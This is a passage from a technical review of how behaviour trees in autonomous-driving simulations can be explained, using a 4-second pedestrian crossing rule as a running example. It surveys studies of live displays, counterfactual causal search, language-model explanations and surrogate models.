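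Nineteen participants said that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan. One used them to find where the system had interpreted a request differently than intended. People reported a higher workload with the full version than with the main steps alone, and they completed no more of the task. Six participants were puzzled or frustrated when similar requests led to different plans. The visible steps could not show why the plans differed, because the variation came from the language model that wrote them.

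The scale in this study asks people whether they feel able to explain the robot's behaviour. It doesn't check their explanations.

### Sharing control with a machine

If a person and a machine steer together, researchers can measure whether information about the machine changes what the person does. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people who guided a robot arm by joystick. The robot guessed which object the person wanted and blended its own movement with theirs:

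$$u = (1 - \alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r.$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_r$ is the robot's, and $\alpha$ rises with the robot's confidence in its guess. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the robot's command has a weight of 70%, so a wrong guess pulls the arm strongly towards the wrong object.

Belsare and colleagues kept this control method the same and varied only what people learned about the robot's guess of their goal. One display drew a box around the object the robot had selected. A more detailed one drew boxes around all the candidates, with a confidence score for each. Two spoken versions gave similar information. All four versions increased the share of time in which the guess was correct, compared with the same assistance without feedback. The guess also changed less often, which suggests that people were making clearer corrections.

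More detail did not consistently improve results further. In the simpler task, 52% of participants liked the detailed display best, but in a more cluttered task, 48% preferred the single box and only 16% the detailed display. Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the cluttered task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. The nearest behaviour-tree equivalent of the single box would be a display that marks only the running action. That might be enough for someone who has to react quickly, but not for someone who wants to know the reason for the action.

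The drawbacks of getting information about a partner can also outweigh the benefits. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023), 30 people shared control of a simulated car online. Each drive consisted of three steps rather than real-time driving. At each step, participants looked at a picture of the scene, chose an action such as "turn left" from a menu, and saw the result of adding their action to the partner's.

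The partner was either "capable" or "confused", and participants didn't know which. A transparent partner chose actions that revealed its type, while an opaque one chose actions that didn't. Participants scored higher with the opaque partner across the three driving tasks, and the difference was significant for passing and turning but not for parking. They did not clearly prefer either partner.

In a second study, 13 people built towers with a robot arm. They identified the transparent robot's type correctly 75% of the time and the opaque robot's 48% of the time, which is about chance. Their towers still scored higher with the opaque robot. Most of the score depended on picking the same block as the robot, and the opaque robot picked the same blocks whichever type it was. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that this consistency made it easier to anticipate, even though people were less able to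 identify its type.

These findings show that knowing more about a machine's internal state does not guarantee better results, and that applies to live displays too. But they are not evidence against live displays, because the transparent partner had to use some of its few moves to reveal its type, while a simulated pedestrian can cross in the same way whether or not its tree is on the screen. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues also found that transparency becomes more worthwhile when partners work together for longer.

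### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

The Bath experiments show that people's confidence can differ widely from their accuracy. Online, 68% of those without the display said they understood the robot's objective, although their average score was 1.86 out of 6. The display raised the average by 1.53 points but barely changed the share who said they understood. In person, it raised accuracy by a similar amount, but the share who said they understood rose from 50% to 89%. Asking viewers whether a display helps is therefore a poor way to measure how much they have learned.

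Explaining a past action is also easier than predicting a new one. In the crossing example, suppose a viewer sees several cars, all travelling at 10 m/s. The pedestrian keeps walking while a car is at least 40 m away and turns back when it is closer. If the condition is labelled just "car close", the viewer may reasonably conclude that the rule depends on distance. They could then explain every decision they had seen, and the colours would seem to confirm it.

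Two new cars would expose the mistake:

| Car | Arrival time | Prediction from a 40 m rule | What the tree does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m away at 5 m/s | 6.0 s | turn back | cross |
| 50 m away at 15 m/s | 3.3 s | cross | turn back |

The viewer would be wrong both times. A label with the full rule, "a car arrives in under 4 seconds", or a demonstration with cars at different speeds could prevent these mistakes. Watching more cars at 10 m/s would only make the viewer more confident.

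None of these studies asked viewers of a live plan to predict decisions in new situations like this, and CARJAN has had no user study yet. Researchers have tested verbal explanations generated from behaviour trees, but a limited search found no study of a live behaviour-tree display with drivers, passengers or test engineers, though one may exist.

Test engineers are the most likely users of such a display. Unlike visitors to a science centre, they know the software, watch the same scenario many times and are usually looking for a fault. Researchers could plant a fault in a pedestrian's tree, such as the misspelt zone in the CARJAN example, and measure how long engineers take to find it with the live colours, with a still picture of the tree and with only the log.

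## Can a highlighted node answer a "why" question?

An engineer debugging a pedestrian's tree will eventually ask why the pedestrian did one thing and not another. On the last tick of the four-tick trace, a live display marks the condition as successful, "return to kerb" as running and "cross" as inactive. The display shows which nodes ran and what they returned, but not what would have had to be different for the pedestrian to keep crossing.

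Questions of the form "why A and not B?" are contrastive, and the answer depends on B as well as A. Two people looking at the same display can therefore need different answers. Someone who asks why the pedestrian turned back instead of walking on needs to hear about the approaching car. Someone who asks why it turned back on the fourth tick instead of the third needs to hear that the car was exactly 4.0 seconds away on the third, which the rule doesn't count as close.

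### Naming the parent node

In *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) made what they believe was the first attempt to generate explanations from behaviour trees. They observe that a tree displayed on a screen cannot answer users' questions about it, so they wrote short algorithms that can. Their main example is a mobile robot that collects gearbox parts and inserts a large gear into a machine.

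The algorithms work on a simplified tree that leaves out decorators and any control node that shares a name with one of its children. What remains is a hierarchy of a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. The robot can then answer five questions.

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| What are you doing? | the name of the running node |
| Why are you doing this? | the nearest ancestor with a different name |
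| What is your subgoal? | the name of the subtree that contains the running node |
| What is your goal? | the name of the root |
| How do you achieve your goal (or subgoal)? | the named steps below it |

When asked why it is scanning its surroundings, the robot replies, "I scan scene for collision avoidance in order to insert large gear." This answer puts the upward reading that Ögren and Sprague recommend into a sentence, and it depends on good names in the same way. In a second example, a simulated taxi answers, "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger." The algorithm allows this answer because it only checks that the two names differ, and these differ by one word.

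If the designer of the crossing example named the root "reach the far side" and the Sequence "avoid the car", the pedestrian's answer on the fourth tick would be "I return to kerb in order to avoid the car". That answer is true and may be enough for a casual viewer. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adults preferred explanations that named a goal over those that named a belief, more than children did. But the answer would be the same whether the car was 1 second or 3.9 seconds away, and it leaves out the rule that determines whether the pedestrian turns back or walks on. The algorithm also starts from the running node, so a viewer can't use it to find out why "cross" is not running.

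Another of their algorithms answers "What went wrong?" It looks for a Fallback whose first child has failed and names the failed leaf, for example "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed" (the chuck is the machine's clamp). This suits their robot, whose Fallbacks contain a normal procedure and a recovery. But in the crossing example, the first child fails whenever no car is close. On each of the first three ticks, the algorithm would report "I could not reach the far side because a car arrives in under 4 seconds failed", even though the pedestrian was walking there without trouble.

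Han and colleagues come closest to answering a contrastive question in their taxi example, where the taxi drives three extra steps to avoid a toll. Because a viewer might expect the direct route, they put the tree for the actual route beside a tree for the expected one and highlight the actions that differ. The viewer learns where the routes diverge, but not that the toll costs the taxi more than the three extra steps do, because neither tree contains the costs.

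Another group extended these algorithms to answer "What will you do next if the current action succeeds?", which is closer to the prediction test that the studies of live plans left out. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) extended them by having the robot track the assumptions its task depends on, so that it could explain a failure before it happened. In a user study, they compared this robot with one that reacted only to errors. Han and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. They say they chose the questions on analytical grounds and that nobody yet knows which causal questions people would ask a robot.

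### From ancestors to causes

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) write a "why" question as why(*A*, *B*), where *A* is what happened and *B* is an alternative that could not have happened at the same time. The answer consists of a reason, which is something that was true, and a counterfactual, which is a change that would have produced *B*.

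The main example is a robot that reads out sequences for a person to memorise. If asked why it ended the exercise instead of repeating the sequence, the robot might answer that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. This tells the listener what the robot reacted to and roughly where the threshold is.

Each time a node runs, the method must record the node's status, any action it chose, and every change to the values that describe the situation. Time is therefore counted in node executions rather than ticks. A log of statuses alone, such as Groot2's, wouldn't be enough, because it would show that the condition succeeded on the fourth tick but not that the car was 35 m away.

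The next step is to turn the tree into a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. Every node $i$ gets a variable $E_i$ for whether it ran and a variable $r_i$ for its status. An action node also gets a variable $d_i$ for its decision, because a single leaf may choose between several actions. The arrows follow from the rules for Sequences and Fallbacks. A leftmost child's $E_i$ has an arrow from its parent's $E$ variable, while any other child's $E_i$ has an arrow from the status of the sibling on its left. A control node's status has arrows from the statuses of its children.

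So far the graph covers only the tree, so someone who knows the system has to add which values each leaf reads, which it can change and which actions it can choose. They also supply a "state model", a second causal graph of how the values affect one another. In the crossing example, the car's distance and speed together determine its arrival time.

A leaf may read a value and then overwrite it, which would make the value its own cause. Love and colleagues avoid this loop by adding a new copy of each value to the graph for each stage of the tick, so the old copy affects the leaf, which affects the new copy.

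### The fourth tick as a causal graph

Their illustrative tree has the same shape as the crossing example, so the method applies directly to the crossing. Both trees have a Sequence containing a condition and an action, with a second action beside the Sequence. The main variables for the fourth tick are as follows.

| Variable | What determines it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| arrival time | distance divided by speed | 35 / 10 = 3.5 s |
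| status of the condition | Success if the arrival time is under 4 s, otherwise Failure | Success |
| whether "return to kerb" runs | true if the condition succeeded | true |
| status of "return to kerb" | the action's own code | Running |
| status of the Sequence | its first child that did not succeed | Running |
| whether "cross" runs | true if the Sequence failed | false |

The engineer wants to know why the pedestrian did not keep crossing. In the notation of Love and colleagues, the question is

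$$\text{why}(E_{\text{cross}} = \text{false},\; E_{\text{cross}} = \text{true}).$$

The search collects every variable that has a path of arrows to $E_{\text{cross}}$. It sets one of them to a different value, ignoring whatever normally determines that variable, and recalculates everything downstream. Causal theorists call this an intervention and write it with the *Do* operator. If "cross" now runs, the search has found an explanation. It then restores the original value and tries the next change.

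| Change on the fourth tick | Condition | Sequence | Does "cross" run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the car's speed is 9 m/s (3.9 s away) | Success | Running | no |
| the car's speed is 8 m/s (4.4 s away) | Failure | Failure | yes |
| the car's distance is 40 m (4.0 s away) | Failure | Failure | yes |
| the condition returns Failure | Failure | Failure | yes |
| "return to kerb" returns Failure | Success | Failure | yes |
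| the Sequence does not run | Inactive | Inactive | no |

The second row contains the answer to the engineer's question. The pedestrian turned back because the car was 35 m away at 10 m/s and would have arrived in 3.5 seconds. At 8 m/s it would have taken 4.4 seconds, and the pedestrian would have kept crossing.

The search minimises the number of variables changed, not the size of each change. It tests continuous quantities such as speed only at intervals, so it can't find the exact boundary, 35 / 4 = 8.75 m/s, unless that speed is one of the values tested. With steps of 1 m/s, the nearest tested speed that works is 8 m/s. With steps of 5 m/s, it is 5 m/s, which is also a true counterfactual but would give the engineer a poor idea of the rule.

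The change also applies only to this tick. It slows the car to 8 m/s but leaves it 35 m away, whereas a car that had driven at 8 m/s since the first tick would still be 38 m away. The pedestrian would keep crossing either way here, but in a borderline case the two readings of "if the car had been slower" could give different answers.

The fifth row might interest a safety engineer more than the second, because it shows that the pedestrian would have walked on in front of the car if "return to kerb" had failed. The search finds this other half of the Sequence's failure region without anyone having to think of it.

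### Several answers, and what they can hide

Each row that ends in "yes" is a separate explanation, and so are two changes the table leaves out, a longer arrival time and a failed Sequence. A tree of five nodes therefore gives at least six explanations. The engineer learns very little from some of them. For example, one explanation is that "Cross" did not run because the Sequence did not fail, which anyone who knows what a Fallback does could have worked out from the display.

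Such answers can also prevent the search from finding better ones, because it stops once it has found an explanation that changes only one variable. Suppose two cars are close, and the condition succeeds if either car's arrival time is under 4 seconds. Slowing only one car would change nothing. Slowing both would let the pedestrian keep crossing, but the search never tries this because it has already found that "cross" would run if the condition had failed.

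The engineer can learn more by then asking why the condition succeeded instead of failing. No single car accounts for that, so the search turns to pairs and finds that both cars mattered. Love and colleagues designed their method with such follow-up questions in mind, and an engineer may need several to work back from a node to something on the street.

Pairs are expensive, though. With $N$ variables and $R$ alternative values for each, there are

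$$\binom{N}{D} R^D$$

ways to change $D$ of them at once. For 177 variables with ten alternatives each, that is 1,770 single changes but about 1.6 million pairs. In practice the number is much smaller, because many variables have only two or three possible values and the search ignores any that can't affect the outcome in question.

Follow-up questions can also be about an earlier tick. If only the tree changes a value, such as a flag, then the value at the start of one tick is the same as at the end of the tick before, and the search can continue from there. Traffic, however, changes between ticks. The car was 40 m away on the third tick and 35 m away on the fourth, and the tree didn't cause the change. To trace the distance back, the state model would need a rule for how the car moves between ticks.

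Searching even one tick for causes is an improvement on naming an ancestor. For the same question, "Why are you doing this?", Han and colleagues' algorithm would return only the Sequence, while the causal search would also return the condition and the values behind it. The causal search can also explain why a node did not run, why it failed, or why it chose one action over another. Love and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method by Petter Ögren and Jens Alfredson would find the same reasons for a node's running, but only after someone has converted the tree into a special form. That method can't answer the other types of question.

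### Finding a planted cause

To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a tree from a starting situation, changed one value and ran it again. If the behaviour differed, they asked why the tree acted as it did at the first difference, rather than as it had in the first run. The method passed if its explanations included the changed value.

The 1,800 comparisons used randomly generated trees with two, four or eight leaves and random sets of 4, 8 or 12 true-or-false values that affected one another. In 1,113 of them, the change made no difference to the behaviour, so there was nothing to explain. In the other 687, the method found the altered value every time.

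The second test used a 33-node tree for the memory exercise, with 26 values and a simulated person. Its causal graph had 177 variables and 406 arrows. Love and colleagues made the simulated person very frustrated, or set their attention, reaction speed or memory to zero, and repeated each change with 50 sets of random noise. The behaviour changed in 196 of the 200 comparisons, and the method again always found the altered value.

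| | Random trees | Memory exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,800 | 200 |
| Behaviour changed | 687 | 196 |
| Altered value among the explanations | 687 | 196 |
| Explanations per question, average (most) | 3.7 (14) | 9.7 (37) |
| Seconds per question, average (longest) | 0.03 (0.37) | 0.52 (1.30) |

The perfect score is good evidence that the program builds its causal graphs properly and has no serious bugs, but it is little evidence that the explanations are good. The search tries changing every value that could have affected the outcome, including the one that the experimenters altered. If the causal graph is right, changing that value back has to restore the original behaviour, so a correct program should score close to 100% almost by design.

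It also gives a full score no matter how many other explanations accompany the right one. A single question about the memory exercise could return 37 explanations, in no order of importance. The number depended heavily on what had changed. Questions about frustration, which affects only one leaf, produced 1.1 explanations on average, while questions about memory, which affects five, produced 18.6.

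Love and colleagues agree that people generally prefer a few relevant reasons, and they suggest filters. One would keep only the variables for which every change leads to the alternative. In the crossing example, this filter would remove the car's speed, since the pedestrian would still have turned back at 9 m/s or 12 m/s. It would remove the distance for the same reason, so both parts of the most useful answer would be lost. A filter for plausibility seems more promising for traffic. It could drop cases such as a car standing still in the middle of a fast road, though someone would have to supply figures for how common each situation is.

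No people took part in these tests. Love and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether explanations are correct before asking whether they help. This is reasonable, since a clear but wrong explanation could do more harm than none. It is still unknown whether an engineer would find a planted fault faster with counterfactuals than with coloured nodes.

### What the method has to take for granted

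The search reruns a leaf's code with different values to find what the leaf would have done. This requires the code to be deterministic, meaning the same values always give the same result. Love and colleagues say this requirement is probably the biggest limitation of their approach.

Traffic models often break this assumption. For example, GeoScenario's condition for all-way stops is partly random. If an engineer asked why a car went first at such a stop, the search might rerun that condition and get the opposite result without having changed anything. A simulator could avoid this by recording the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Love and colleagues did this for the noise in their simulated person. The explanation would then be that the car went first by chance.

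A more practical problem is that if the search reran "return to kerb" in CARJAN, it would send the command to CARLA again. Love and colleagues split each action into a decision and its execution, so the search can test a decision without executing it. But to predict whether the pedestrian would have reached the kerb, the search would still need a stand-in for the simulator. The current version of their method also covers only Sequences, Fallbacks and leaves, so it can't yet explain trees with Parallel nodes or decorators.

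The other assumption is that the added knowledge is correct. If the state model for the crossing example lacked the arrow from speed to arrival time, the search would never return speed. It would still return the distance, so the engineer would get a true answer with no sign that another was missing. The engineer could then make the same mistake as the viewer who concluded that the rule was about 40 m.

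A mistake in the arithmetic would be worse than a missing arrow. Suppose the model used a fixed speed of 10 m/s for every car, and the pedestrian turned back from a car that was 50 m away and travelling at 15 m/s. The model would calculate an arrival time of 5 seconds and predict that the pedestrian kept crossing. An engineer who compared this prediction with the record would at least notice that something was wrong. The tests could not show how often such errors would occur in practice, because the state model used the same rules as the simulated world. They also could not show errors in the values a leaf reads, because the method assumes the recorded values are correct.

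One can omit the list of inputs and assume that every leaf reads and writes everything. The search then misses fewer causes but has far more changes to try. AJAN's trees may work better, because each condition is a query that names the facts it needs. A program could probably compile the list of inputs from these queries, although someone would still have to describe how the facts depend on one another.

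### Templates and language models

Han and colleagues' program produces explanations by filling the gaps in template sentences with node names. A template could also turn the causal search's formal statements into sentences, such as "The pedestrian turned back because the car's speed was 10 m/s. At 8 m/s, the pedestrian would have kept crossing." Template answers sound stiff, as the taxi's answer shows, and each template covers only one type of question.

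A language model could take any question asked in ordinary words. Christian Tagliamonte and colleagues proposed giving a model the tree, its current state and any assumptions that had turned out false, and letting it write the explanation. Love and colleagues see the appeal but object that nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what the tree did. For CARJAN's pedestrian, a model might well write that it looked over its shoulder, saw a car and turned back. If the glance is only an animation, that explanation is plausible but false, because a faithful one has to name the facts that the condition tested.

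Love and colleagues measured how often this kind of error occurs by repeating the memory exercise with two language models, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and deepseek-r1:32b (32 billion). Each received a description of the task, the tree, the state model and the full record of the run, plus examples of correct explanations. One prompt asked for a single reason, and a longer one asked for several reasons with counterfactuals.

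| | Usable answers | Found the altered value | Runs that named a non-existent variable | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, one reason | 190 | 6% | 188 | 2.3 |
| phi4, several reasons | 195 | 20% | 161 | 4.3 |
| deepseek-r1, one reason | 195 | 45% | 8 | 14.3 |
| deepseek-r1, several reasons | 179 | 53% | 31 | 23.8 |
| causal search | 196 | 100% | none | 0.5 |

Some of the non-existent variables were real ones with slightly wrong names, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", corresponded to nothing in the system. When the models picked a real cause, they often gave it the wrong value.

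The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models with the shorter prompt. They could name only one reason, and a question about this tree has nearly ten valid ones on average, so a correct answer could easily miss the altered value. Love and colleagues therefore also counted how often the reasons were valid causes. Even by this measure, only 59% of deepseek-r1's reasons were correct with the shorter prompt.

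These models were small even when the researchers tested them, and much stronger ones are available now, so the 53% is a poor guide to what a language model could do today. Love and colleagues also concede that splitting the work among several models, such as one to find the relevant part of the record and another to trace causes, might have done better. They still expect the same problems to persist because, they argue, language models will always make some things up. They may be right, but an engineer couldn't infer from this whether errors would affect one explanation in two or one in a thousand.

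Giving the language model less to work out also seems to help. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) approximated an agent's behaviour with a decision tree, extracted the path through it for one situation and gave the language model only that path. The explanations were more accurate than those from the comparison methods, and lay people found them as helpful as a human expert's for predicting the agent's next action. The decision tree only approximated the agent, so even a perfect account of the tree could misdescribe the agent. With a behaviour tree, the language model could describe the program that actually controls the agent.

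An explanation should be accurate, but people also have to understand and trust it. *Templated vs. Generative*, a 2024 user study by Gregory LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues, compared templated and generated explanations of robot failures. According to Love and colleagues, participants found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than the templated ones. This is surprising, because these models are best at producing fluent language. The study covered one generation of models and explanations of failures, so the result may not apply to a newer model explaining an ordinary decision in traffic.

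Love and colleagues suggest using language models for the steps that their own method leaves out. A model could translate the engineer's question into a formal query. After the causal search finds the reasons, the model could put them into a readable sentence or pick the most relevant few out of 37. Mistakes are still possible both in translating the question and in wording the answer. "Why did it stop?" could refer to the pedestrian or the car, and "because the car was fast" omits the number that made the answer useful.

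An engineer can check a counterfactual no matter who or what wrote it. If the counterfactual is that the pedestrian would have kept crossing had the car been travelling at 8 m/s, the engineer can set the car's speed to 8 m/s, keep everything else as it was on the fourth tick and rerun the tree.

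## Which reasons lie outside the tree?

Suppose that on the fourth tick of the crossing example, the pedestrian's tree receives a distance of 35 m when the car is really 45 m away. At 10 m/s this gives an arrival time of 3.5 seconds, so the condition succeeds and the pedestrian turns back. The true arrival time is 4.5 seconds, so the pedestrian should have kept crossing under its own rule.

| | Correct input | Wrong input |
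|---|---|---|
| True distance of the car | 35 m | 45 m |
| Distance the tree receives | 35 m | 35 m |
| True arrival time | 3.5 s | 4.5 s |
| condition: a car arrives in under 4 seconds | Success | Success |
| action: return to kerb | Running | Running |
| action: cross | Inactive | Inactive |

A live display would look the same in both cases, and it would be accurate in both, because the pedestrian did turn back when the condition succeeded. It shows the agent's reason but not whether the reason was true. A counterfactual search wouldn't expose the error either, since it starts from the recorded values. Philosophers of action similarly distinguish a motivating reason, which is what someone acted on, from a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of the act.

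The opposite error is more dangerous. If the car is 35 m away but the tree receives a distance of 45 m, the condition fails and the pedestrian walks on in front of the car. The display then shows the same harmless-looking pattern as on the second tick.

Simulators should make such errors rare. Queiroz and colleagues assume that the simulation holds a true picture of the world, and Larter and colleagues give their collision-seeking pedestrian perfect knowledge of the car's distance and speed. But a script may still measure the distance from the wrong point, or a message may arrive late. Late data makes an approaching car seem farther away than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error.

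A designer may also add errors on purpose. Larter and colleagues suggest adding noise to condition nodes to imitate people who misjudge how far away a car is. The wrong distance is then an intended part of the simulated person's behaviour, and an engineer who corrected it would spoil the test. The node colours are the same whether the error is deliberate or a bug. In a simulation, the display could print the true distance next to the one the tree received, but on a real road the true distance isn't available.

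### Rule, purpose and justification

Even when the inputs are correct, an engineer may want to know why the pedestrian follows this rule. The tree contains the rule that produced the act, which is to return to the kerb if a car will arrive in under 4 seconds. Good node names can also convey the rule's purpose, meaning what the designer wanted it to achieve, such as keeping the pedestrian out of the car's way. But the tree usually doesn't contain the rule's justification, meaning whatever makes it a good way to achieve that purpose.

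The difference matters when a rule works as written and still produces a bad decision. Suppose the road is 6 m wide and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s. They set off when a car is 75 m away, travelling at 10 m/s. After 3.6 seconds they have walked 5 m, and the car is 39 m, or 3.9 seconds, away. The condition succeeds and the pedestrian turns back. They would have reached the far kerb in another 0.7 seconds, but going back takes 3.6 seconds, so they get off the road only 0.3 seconds before the car arrives.

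Every node has worked as specified, and a live display would look the same as it did for the sensible retreat on the fourth tick. If the tree was meant to keep the pedestrian safe, the rule is unjustified here because it doesn't account for how far the pedestrian has already walked. But another designer might have written the same tree to test how an automated car reacts to someone who suddenly turns round. The late retreat would then be a useful test case and need no correction.

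The tree doesn't record where the 4 seconds came from either. The designer may have measured real pedestrians, added a safety margin to a walking time, or copied a default value from another project. Larter and colleagues suggest that a program could tune such parameters on recorded traffic, with separate scenarios for tuning and testing. The reason for using 4 seconds would then be that it fitted the recordings best, and anyone who doubted that would have to examine them.

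The order of the branches can also mislead a reader, because the drawing doesn't show whether the designer chose that order for a reason. "Return to kerb" is to the left of "cross" because avoiding a car matters more than getting across, and swapping them would change what the pedestrian does. In a larger tree, two neighbouring branches might start with conditions that can never both be true, such as "the light is red" and "the light is green". Swapping those branches would change nothing, and the designer may just have thought of one first.

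A single node can also contain several reasons. Neis and colleagues describe a pedestrian in CARJAN who may walk to the edge of the road, look over their shoulder, lean forward to signal that they want to cross, and then choose a path. One SPARQL query determines that choice from the distance to the vehicle, signs of what the vehicle is about to do (such as slowing down or turning its wheels), and a behaviour strategy that the user has set for this pedestrian. If the query finds a match, the node's colour doesn't show which of the three made the difference. Two pedestrians with the same tree can act differently at the same moment because one has a bolder strategy, which is stored as a value rather than a node.

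The motion planner makes further choices below the tree. To explain why a car took one path and not another, a display would need to show the rejected paths and the penalty for each.

### Whose decision does the tree explain?

In a scenario test, the engineer usually cares most about the vehicle under test. If it brakes too late for the pedestrian, the engineer can't find out why from the pedestrian's tree.

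This follows from how engineers set up the tests, since the trees control the surrounding road agents and the vehicle under test runs its own driving software. *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a CARLA setup in which behaviour trees run in parallel for all the other cars, while the vehicle under test is an AI-based agent that receives only a starting position and a destination.

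The pedestrian's tree is still useful evidence about a collision, although it doesn't explain anything the vehicle did. It shows when the pedestrian turned back, and therefore how much time the vehicle had to react, which can help to assign blame. If the pedestrian turned back 3.5 seconds before the car arrived, the driving system had a fair chance of avoiding the collision, but it probably didn't if the pedestrian turned back only half a second before.

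Even for the surrounding cars, the tree may not contain the reason that interests the engineer. The system in *Automatic Generation of Scenarios* translates each scene in an abstract sequence into behaviour for every surrounding car. Afterwards, it checks whether the intended scenes occurred in order. One resulting tree makes a car drive forward and then change lane. The car changes lane because the test required it at that point, not because of anything in the traffic, such as a slow lorry ahead.

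Some vehicles under test also run behaviour trees, and a live display of those trees could explain part of the vehicles' behaviour. But viewers who see only the pedestrian's tree beside a video of the whole scene can easily assume that it explains the vehicle's behaviour as well as the pedestrian's.

### A readable pedestrian need not be a realistic one

The 4-second rule fully explains the simulated pedestrian's decisions, but it is a poor explanation of real pedestrians' decisions because it depends only on the car's arrival time. When two cars would arrive at the same time, people are more likely to cross in front of the faster one.

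Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, built a model that reproduces this effect. They tested it on data from an earlier virtual-reality experiment, in which 20 people stood beside a two-lane road and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. In six of the situations, the car kept a constant speed:

| Arrival time at the start | Slower car (6.94 m/s) | Faster car (13.89 m/s) | 4-second rule |
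|---|---|---|---|
| 2.29 s | 15.90 m away | 31.81 m away | don't cross |
| 4.58 s | 31.81 m away | 63.61 m away | cross |
| 6.87 s | 47.71 m away | 95.42 m away | cross |

One explanation for the effect is looming, the apparent growth of an object as it approaches. A car of width $w$ at distance $d$ fills an angle of roughly $w/d$. If its speed is $v$ and its arrival time is $\tau = d/v$, that angle grows at the rate

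$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx \frac{wv}{d^2} = \frac{w}{d\,\tau}.$$

If two cars would arrive at the same time, the faster one is farther away, so its image grows more slowly and it looks less threatening. For example, the image of a car 1.8 m wide and 4.58 seconds away grows by about 0.7 degrees a second at 6.94 m/s, but only half as fast at 13.89 m/s.

Wang and colleagues gave a simulated pedestrian noisy vision and a dislike of looming, then let it learn by trial and error when to cross. It learned to prefer gaps in front of faster cars, though no rule specified this. The researchers suggest that this preference, which others have called a bias, may be a sensible response to imperfect eyesight. The experiment had only 280 trials and the car never reacted to the pedestrian, but the effect also appears in other studies.

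The same research shows that people are more willing to cross when a nearby car is moving slowly, apparently because they take the low speed as a sign that the driver is giving way. The pedestrian in the crossing example would behave similarly, but for a different reason. If a braking car is 20 m away and has slowed to 4 m/s, its distance divided by its speed is 5 seconds, so the pedestrian crosses. The tree uses only this division and contains nothing about the driver's intentions, so an engineer would be wrong to read it as an account of what people think, even though the behaviour matches.

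Field studies add influences that the rule leaves out. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians react to automated trucks, summarises several of them. In a study of 1,107 pedestrians in Mumbai and Kolhapur, India, people were less likely to accept a gap if the vehicle was large, if they were alone or if they had waited a long time. In Babol, Iran, a long wait had the opposite effect. In both studies, people were less likely to cross in front of faster vehicles. This can be reconciled with the apparently contrary virtual-reality research if the vehicles being compared are at similar distances, because the faster one then arrives sooner.

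The results on waiting are harder to reconcile, and a designer who wanted a realistic pedestrian would have to decide which city's pedestrians to imitate. That decision would be one of the main reasons for the pedestrian's behaviour, but it would appear in the tree only as a number or a condition.

Simple trees can still be useful for testing. A simulated pedestrian who hesitates can reveal a braking fault even if real people hesitate differently. But an engineer could conclude too much from a successful test. If an automated car copes with a thousand simulated pedestrians who obey the 4-second rule, that is only weak evidence that it will cope with people who judge a car by how fast it seems to grow.

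### When a leaf calls a neural network

A reader could find every rule discussed so far by opening the node or its query, but this isn't possible with a neural network. According to Neis and colleagues, designers can use AJAN's plug-ins to add outside learning or planning methods to an agent's tree. When a leaf calls a neural network, a live display shows that the leaf ran and what status it returned, but not why the network produced its output.

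How much this matters depends on when the network takes over. In HAIL, the forerunner of CARJAN, it did so only after the tree had chosen a route, so the tree still explained the choice of route but not the exact steps.

A decision is harder to explain when the network is in a condition. In the crossing example, the condition might use a network to estimate the probability that the driver will give way. The pedestrian walks on if the probability is above 0.5 and turns back otherwise. The display might show that the probability was 0.48, and a counterfactual search could add that 0.51 would have changed the decision. But the engineer wants to know what about the car led to 0.48, and finding that out requires a method for examining the network itself.

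### Fitting a simple model to an opaque one

One such method is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the behaviour of a system that people can't read. Surrogates are commonly used to explain black boxes, but unlike a behaviour tree, they don't choose the agent's actions.

In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues built a surrogate model for autonomous boats. They wanted explanations that would keep up with a commercial system whose developers constantly add new behaviours. Ten simulated missions gave them 5,056 examples of what a boat was doing, each with five facts about its state, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. They then trained a decision tree to predict which of six behaviours the boat was carrying out. They explained its predictions using Shapley values, which divide the difference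 between a given prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs.

The decision tree was right about 90% of the time in simulation. In a trial with two real boats on the Charles River in Boston, it was right in 99% of 1,331 cases. The trial may have been easier, though, since it didn't include "hold position", one of the behaviours the model had confused with others in simulation.

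These percentages measure whether the surrogate predicted the right behaviour, not whether it gave the right reason. A surrogate for the crossing example that was trained only on cars at 10 m/s could learn the mistaken 40 m rule and still predict every retreat.

Gavriilidis and colleagues give an example of a false explanation. The boat had already started a survey, but a misleading value for its type of progress led the surrogate to a wrong account of what the boat was doing. The surrogate had used three inputs to reach this prediction, but the Shapley values attributed it to only one, so the two explanations of the same mistake disagreed. Gavriilidis and colleagues think errors like this arose because the boat's software used some internal state that their five inputs didn't include, a gap that more training data wouldn't fix.

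Surrogates can also add purposes that nobody wrote into the system. In *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Montese (2024) turned recorded driving into a graph of situations and actions described in ordinary words, then treated the driver as if it had desires and intentions, such as a desire to stop for a pedestrian. This can help people notice strange behaviour. But the analyst listed those desires, whereas the name "return to kerb" at least comes from the person who designed the pedestrian.

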